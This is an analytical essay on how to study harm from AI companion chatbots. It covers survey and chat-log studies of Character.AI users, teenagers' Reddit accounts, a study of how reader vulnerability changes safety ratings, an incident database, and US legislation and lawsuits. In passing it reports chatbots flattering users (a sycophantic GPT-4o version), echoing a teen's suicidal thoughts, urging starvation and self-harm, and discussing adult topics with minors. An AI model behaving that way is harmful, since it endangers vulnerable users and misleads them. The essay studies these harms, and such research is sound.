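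Not all of the anger was about attachment. The same collection includes a complaint from an English-speaking user that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Because the whole model was replaced, the reaction can't show which of its qualities people missed. Posts from people who protested also can't show how the majority who stayed silent felt. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which examines users' online accounts of the loss, notes that there is still little empirical work on losing an AI companion.

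The partial restoration would have allowed a better test. Suppose that surveys before and after August showed poor sleep rising from 20% to 26% among free users who had relied on GPT-4o, and from 20% to 22% among similar paying users who got it back. The difference between the two rises, 4 percentage points, would be an estimate of the effect of losing the model. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a heatwave, but it assumes that their sleep would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful here, because people who pay for a chatbot may well be more attached to it.

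The effect of a withdrawal also depends on how the company carries it out. A company that has to retire a model could give randomly chosen users two months' notice and the rest two weeks, then compare how well the two groups coped. This would isolate the effect of one design choice, the length of notice, because every user would get the same new model.

In November 2025 Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, as Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*. Researchers could measure the restriction's effect by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change. If the younger group began sleeping better while the older group's sleep stayed the same, the restriction would be the likely reason. Researchers would have to recruit participants outside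 the app, since many of the 17-year-olds would have left it. Some minors will also have kept access by giving a false age, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

Such a study would test the effect of losing a whole kind of product rather than a feature. Teenagers' comments on earlier restrictions suggest the results could be mixed. One who had lost several favourite characters wrote that depending on them had been very unhealthy, "but it still hurts". A survey in the first week would probably record the hurt, but it would take a later survey to detect any benefit.

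### Chat logs joined to surveys

Researchers can compare people who use a chatbot in different ways even when there is no experiment or sudden change to study. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, which came to 464,687 messages.

The logs are valuable because people describe their own use differently depending on how researchers ask. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". About 80% of the log donors who gave entertainment as their main reason had conversations involving emotional support, so a study that relied on people's stated main reason would have put most of these donors in the wrong group.

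People who mainly sought companionship reported lower well-being than other users, by 0.48 on a standardized scale. The gap was larger among those who used the app intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. But overall, more intensive users reported higher well-being. Heavy use doesn't seem to be a bad sign in itself, so a company that limited everyone's hours might restrict many users who are doing fine.

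The obvious difficulty is self-selection. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and such people tend to have lower well-being whether or not they use one. The researchers can adjust for the size of someone's social network, but not for a bereavement or an illness that the survey didn't ask about. People who donated their chats may also differ from other users, since those with embarrassing chats have good reason to keep them private.

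A randomized trial of people who already want a companion app would deal with most of this. Researchers could recruit people who are about to download one and pay a random half of them to wait three months, so that both groups contain the same sort of people. The trial would measure the effect of the whole product, which the survey can't do because all of its participants were using the same app.

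Following people over time is a weaker remedy, but it shows what came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in a follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions*. They questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but people who had used it for companionship were not. This is some evidence against the view that companionship in particular makes an app hard to leave.

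The researchers found only an indirect link between use at the start and well-being a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those still using it intensively reported lower well-being. This link was very weak, with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of initial use.

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots may do this harm by replacing time with other people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. Less social contact could therefore lead to more chatbot use instead. For example, someone who moves to a new city may see friends less, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. A third survey could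 show whether chatbot use rises before or after social contact falls.

Almost 63% of the original participants didn't take part in the second survey. The main reason looks fairly harmless, since 704 of the 743 missing people were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and the researchers couldn't contact them. But the people who returned were not typical, as they had used Character.AI less intensively at the start and had reported lower well-being.

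To correct for this, the team used a method named after the economist James Heckman, which estimates how likely each person was to return and then uses that estimate to adjust the results. The method works best with a variable that affects who returns but has no other connection with the outcome. One candidate is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. But that number may be connected with the outcome in another way, since someone who fills in thousands of online surveys may also spend a lot of time at home alone. A simpler precaution for future studies is to ask participants at the start for a second way to reach them.

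The product may also have changed during the study. The surveys ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and the researchers had no access to Character.AI's record of updates to its models, moderation or design. If users grew unhappier during that time, the cause could have been a new model or a new notification scheme. People who joined in different months may also have started with different versions.

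A company can solve the problem of updates during a study by freezing the version for all participants, or at least by recording which version each person used each day. Outsiders could send the chatbot the same hundred test messages every week and note when the answers change, but this wouldn't reveal changes to notifications. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by running an open model themselves. In a randomized trial, an update that reaches both groups at once doesn't bias the comparison between them, but the result then describes a mixture of the old and new versions.

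### What teenagers write about themselves

Users' own accounts are the weakest evidence of what caused a harm, but they can point to harms that no questionnaire covers. Namvarpour and colleagues studied 318 posts on Character.AI's Reddit forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. In them, teenagers describe skipping meals and classes, hiding their use from their families and giving up drawing. One reported spending 89 hours on the app in a week.

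The researchers sorted the posts by six signs psychologists use to recognise behavioural addiction. The most common was conflict, in which people want to continue and feel bad about it. The writers were frustrated with their own use in 18.9% of the posts and described quitting and then going back in 4.7%.

These percentages don't measure how common such problems are among teenagers. The team found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", and then used a language model and a manual check to pick out those by teenagers. Teenagers who use the app happily for an hour a week, or who gave it up without difficulty, would rarely have written a post that matched.

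Some of the signs are also ambiguous. The researchers counted posts about using the app to feel better as mood modification, but people also listen to music to feel better. They counted anger at updates as withdrawal, although users of any software complain when it gets worse. The accounts of lost sleep and missed classes are more worrying, because the users describe harm that they regret.

The posts also describe benefits. About a quarter mention emotional or psychological support, according to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*. One teenager had left school at 15, had seen many therapists and could find no reason to keep going until discovering the app. That teenager might have recovered without the app, just as a writer who blamed it for poor grades might have struggled anyway.

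The posts also can't show the effect of any single feature. The writers were using the model, the characters, the interface and the notifications together, and few of them would have known which part kept them chatting. But some of their remarks suggest experiments. One wrote that it is hard to stop when "the possibilities feel endless". A trial could test this by giving some adult users stories that end and others stories that go on indefinitely, then asking both groups how often they stayed up later than they meant to.

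## Whether the whole product is the right unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the thing a study compares and draws conclusions about. Researchers studying chatbots can choose a model, a feature or a whole product, which is what teenagers are judging when they blame Character.AI for lost sleep. The choice matters because a model can pass its safety tests and still be part of a product that harms people.

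The case for studying whole products rests on four premises. Most people use a product, not a bare model. The parts of a product interact, so results for the parts don't add up to a result for the whole. Harm can build up through answers that would each pass a safety check. The remedies available to a company are often product changes. Each premise is true at least some of the time, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

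### The same answer for different people

Safety tests usually grade an answer without regard to who will read it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the reader's circumstances change the grade. They put questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in those fields wrote descriptions of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once without the client's description and once with it.

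Without a description of the client, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For clients of medium vulnerability, the rating of health advice fell by about a point and the rating of financial advice hardly changed. For the least vulnerable clients, the rating given without a description was, if anything, slightly too strict.

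In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users would get better advice if they explained their circumstances, by adding up to five facts about the client to the question. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge who knew nothing about them. The ratings did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

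The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts. o3 may rate almost any advice lower after being given details of somebody's debts and illnesses. The experiments also covered only single answers, without memory.

Kempermann and colleagues varied the reader and left out the product. Their result is therefore evidence that an answer by itself is too small a unit of analysis, but not that the whole product is the right one. The product matters because it affects who the readers are. Suppose that a model's financial advice is unsafe for 2% of ordinary users and 20% of highly vulnerable ones. If a tenth of a general assistant's users are highly vulnerable, it gives unsafe advice to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8% of its users. If a debt charity puts the same model on its website and 70% of its visitors are highly vulnerable, the figure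 is 14.6%. Tests of the model could measure the two rates, but measuring the share of highly vulnerable users requires data about who uses the product.

### Parts that interact and harms that accumulate

The invented example of models A and B showed how the combined effect of two parts can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the experiments on memory found the same thing in real models. A product with ten features that can each be on or off has 1,024 versions for every model it might run on, so testing every combination is impractical. It makes sense to start with the version that people use.

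*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of reported incidents involving children, discusses how harm can accumulate over many answers. It describes a general-purpose model that passes the standard safety tests and then becomes the basis of a companion app. The app's safety checks assess one answer at a time, so weeks of affectionate answers can make a user dependent without any single answer breaking a rule.

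They apply this reasoning to Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI character. The reasoning is sound, but his case illustrates it poorly. His mother's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot had highly sexual conversations with him and echoed his suicidal thoughts. A competent check of individual messages should have caught both.

A clearer case would be a lonely student who talks to a kind, sensible chatbot every night at eleven and gradually stops accepting invitations, though nobody could point to a bad message. Running a bare model through a hundred simulated evenings would test for this better than grading single answers, but it would leave out the product's memory, which determines what the model remembers from one evening to the next, and its notifications, which affect whether the student keeps coming back.

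The premise about remedies is the weakest of the four. Jiao and colleagues recommend turning off intimate role-play and companion framing for minors by default, with age checks that don't rely on the user's word. A company could do this without changing the model's weights. But where a company makes a fix doesn't determine what researchers should study. For example, tests of the model alone might show that it handles conversations with 13-year-olds badly, and the company might respond by raising its age limit.

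### What 1,331 incidents can show

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Most came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest from two other public databases. The researchers gave each incident one main "failure mode", meaning the failure most directly involved in the harm.

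| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of a setting, such as age-appropriateness (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

They conclude that harm to children from AI is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical rather than merely model-internal". This is closer to a description of what gets reported than a measurement of causes, so it supports studying whole products less strongly than such a measurement would.

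The 15% is a share of incidents that reached the press, a court or a regulator. It doesn't measure how often models fail, because nobody knows how many conversations children had with them. A chatbot that agrees with a teenager's mistaken belief about her own health won't usually make the news, while a school scandal over faked nude photographs will. The researchers warn that slow harms such as dependence are probably under-counted. This bias could hide faults in models, harmful product design or both.

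The argument also depends largely on the definition of "sociotechnical" harm, which Jiao and colleagues define as harm that arises jointly from a model's capability, the people using it and the setting. Nearly every harm fits that definition, including harms that a better model would have prevented.

Their example of Snap's chatbot, My AI, shows how much depends on how a failure is classified. In 2023 the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers classified this as a deployment failure because Snap had put the chatbot into an app with many young users. Someone else could reasonably classify it as a model failure because the model didn't adjust to the user's age. Testing which explanation is better would require running a different model in the same app, or the same model with clearer instructions about age.

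Two annotators coded the incidents independently. On a sample of 150, their agreement on failure modes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers call these findings provisional. They also say that their pairings of harms with failures show association, not causation.

Many of the incidents have nothing to do with chatbots. About a third involve sexualization or sexual exploitation, often through generated images, and one involves a robot that knocked over a child in a shopping centre. The category closest to companion framing, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", accounts for 146 incidents, or 11%. In 49 of those, the main harm to the child was psychological.

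The collection is more useful for finding harms that other methods overlook. In Almendralejo, a Spanish town, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so a survey of its users would have missed them. Chatbots can also affect people who don't use them. For example, a user might never apologize to a sister because a chatbot sided with the user. So even a study of the whole product can be too narrow if it follows only people with accounts.

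### Objections to studying whole products

A finding about a whole product doesn't show which part to repair. Suppose that in a trial, users of a companion app sleep 25 minutes less than people still waiting to download it. To fix the problem, the company's engineers would have to find out whether the notifications, the persona, the memory or the model was responsible.

Withholding one feature at a time, as in the holdouts described earlier, would help identify the cause. The first trial would still have been worth running, because it establishes that there is a harm to explain. A company can also act before it knows the cause by limiting late-night use or warning users.

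Products also change faster than studies finish. The flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only days, while the two surveys of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues spanned about 20 months. Studying models instead would not avoid the problem, because companies replace those too. A company can keep one version fixed during a study, but outside researchers mostly can't, so their results may not apply well to the current version.

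The objection based on shared models is largely right. If 500 health apps run on a model that confuses two drugs with similar names, one test of the model could find the fault. Running 500 separate trials of the apps would be wasteful, and most small developers couldn't afford even one. Faults likely to appear in any product are best looked for in the model, before anyone builds on it. But even if the model passed, the apps would still need testing, just as a car maker that has tested a brake still has to test the cars that use it.

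Companies hold the logs and decide who may switch features on and off, which also makes it much harder for outside researchers to find the harmful feature. Reading a commercial model's activations is harder still. Limited access is less of an obstacle to finding out whether a product does harm, because researchers can recruit its users without the company's permission.

Regulation could improve researchers' access to data. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to users' well-being, and lets approved researchers apply for the platforms' and search engines' data. Kempermann and colleagues thought in 2025 that ChatGPT was increasingly likely to come under these rules as a very large search engine. They argue that researchers could then study real conversations, including how the chatbot's memory affects them, with users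 grouped by vulnerability.

The last objection is that a safer model can shrink the effect of a design feature. In the experiment at Meta, user profiles had almost no effect on one of the models. If every company used a model like that, studying the profiles product by product might be a waste of effort, and improving the model would protect the users of every product at once. For sycophancy, improving the model may well be the better remedy.

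But a better model wouldn't stop a notification from waking someone at 2 a.m. A company may also choose a cheaper, more agreeable model. And the memory experiments showed that a company can't know that a model has made a feature harmless without testing the two together.

### Matching the unit to the question

These objections count against using the product as the only unit. They don't identify a better one for every purpose, because researchers ask different questions. The lost sleep in the invented companion app could lead to four studies:

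| Question | Unit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is there harm? | The whole product | The sleep of people who get the app now and people who have to wait for it |
| Which feature contributes? | One feature within the product | The sleep of users with and without late-night messages, on the same model |
| Which model is worse? | The model within the product | The sleep of users whose companion runs on model A or model B, with the same persona and notifications |
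| By what mechanism? | A step in the process | The model's answers to "goodnight" with and without an internal feature that seems to produce pleading |

A model's safety scores don't measure users' sleep, so a company can't rebut reports of lost sleep by citing them. Similarly, a critic can't use the app's bad result to prove that memory is dangerous, because the trial didn't vary memory.

Part of the mechanism may also be in the user. Interpretability research might explain why the model pleads, and sleep diaries might show that users lie awake thinking about what to write next. Neither alone would fully explain the harm.

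### How the law draws the line

Legislators and courts already have to decide what to hold a company responsible for. No US federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable precautions when they design, develop and operate chatbots. This duty would cover both the model and the rest of the product.

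California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It places duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state, whether or not they trained the model. The operator must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including by referring at-risk users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

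A company can send those reminders without changing the model's weights. The law therefore regulates the product, but it mostly requires particular measures rather than good outcomes, so an operator could send every reminder on time while its users became more dependent.

Kentucky's case against Character.AI goes further. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* (2026) lists the state's allegations: unfair and deceptive practices, exploiting children's data, breaking two sets of privacy rules and unjust enrichment.

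Much of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns product design. The state objects to weak age checks, characters that pass for human, ineffective filters and a lack of warnings. But it also blames Character.AI for how it trained the model. Both arguments help the state get around Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Kentucky argues that the company's own decisions caused the harm, and that the chatbots' words are the company's content because it controls the model as well as the app. For this defendant, it may hardly matter in court whether a harm came from the model or the product's design, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to fix the product.

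In October 2026 the state filed a version without the earlier redactions. According to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, one chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation, and another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. How these chats came about is unclear. If testers were trying to provoke the chatbots, the messages would still be alarming, but they would be weaker evidence of what ordinary users see. Each is also a single message that a filter could have stopped, so neither illustrates the slow harms that most need a study of the whole product. Readers also can't tell from the quotations whether a character's instructions, the model or both produced the words.

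Character.AI said in response to the suit that safety was its priority and that it had gone beyond what the law required by removing open-ended chat for under-18s, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Kentucky says in its complaint that children can still get in with a false birth date and that other harmful features remain. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, denies any part in developing Character.AI's products.

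Companies have other defences in such cases. A psychiatrist interviewed by Frances (2026) in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* expects them to argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness the user already had. Surveys of companion users have the same self-selection problem, and a single case has no control group to help resolve it. Companies may also blame users for bypassing the safeguards, or claim that free speech protects a chatbot's output.

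Character.AI raised the free-speech defence in the lawsuit brought by Setzer's mother. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive that output, as tportal's *Prva velika tužba protiv umjetne inteligencije* reported. The parties settled in January 2026, so that case won't produce a final ruling on the defence.

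Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, so the distinction between a product and its parts now matters in practice. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026) reports that Disney proposes to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to the company's technology, but would not take over the existing apps, the finished conversational models or users' data. Two days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general warned the court of "serious risks posed by specific features of the product", in a notice quoted in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). They want any buyer of the chatbot business to improve its safety features and protect users' chats, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

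Geoghegan (2026) reported in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that on 3 December, attorneys general asked for a week's delay to a hearing on two proposed sales worth $44.7 million in total. Bankruptcy generally doesn't prevent a state from seeking an order to stop unlawful conduct, though it can prevent the state from collecting money. Such an order against Character.AI wouldn't bind Disney just because Disney had licensed the software. But regulators could act against Disney for its own conduct if it used the software to build a new chatbot that broke the law.
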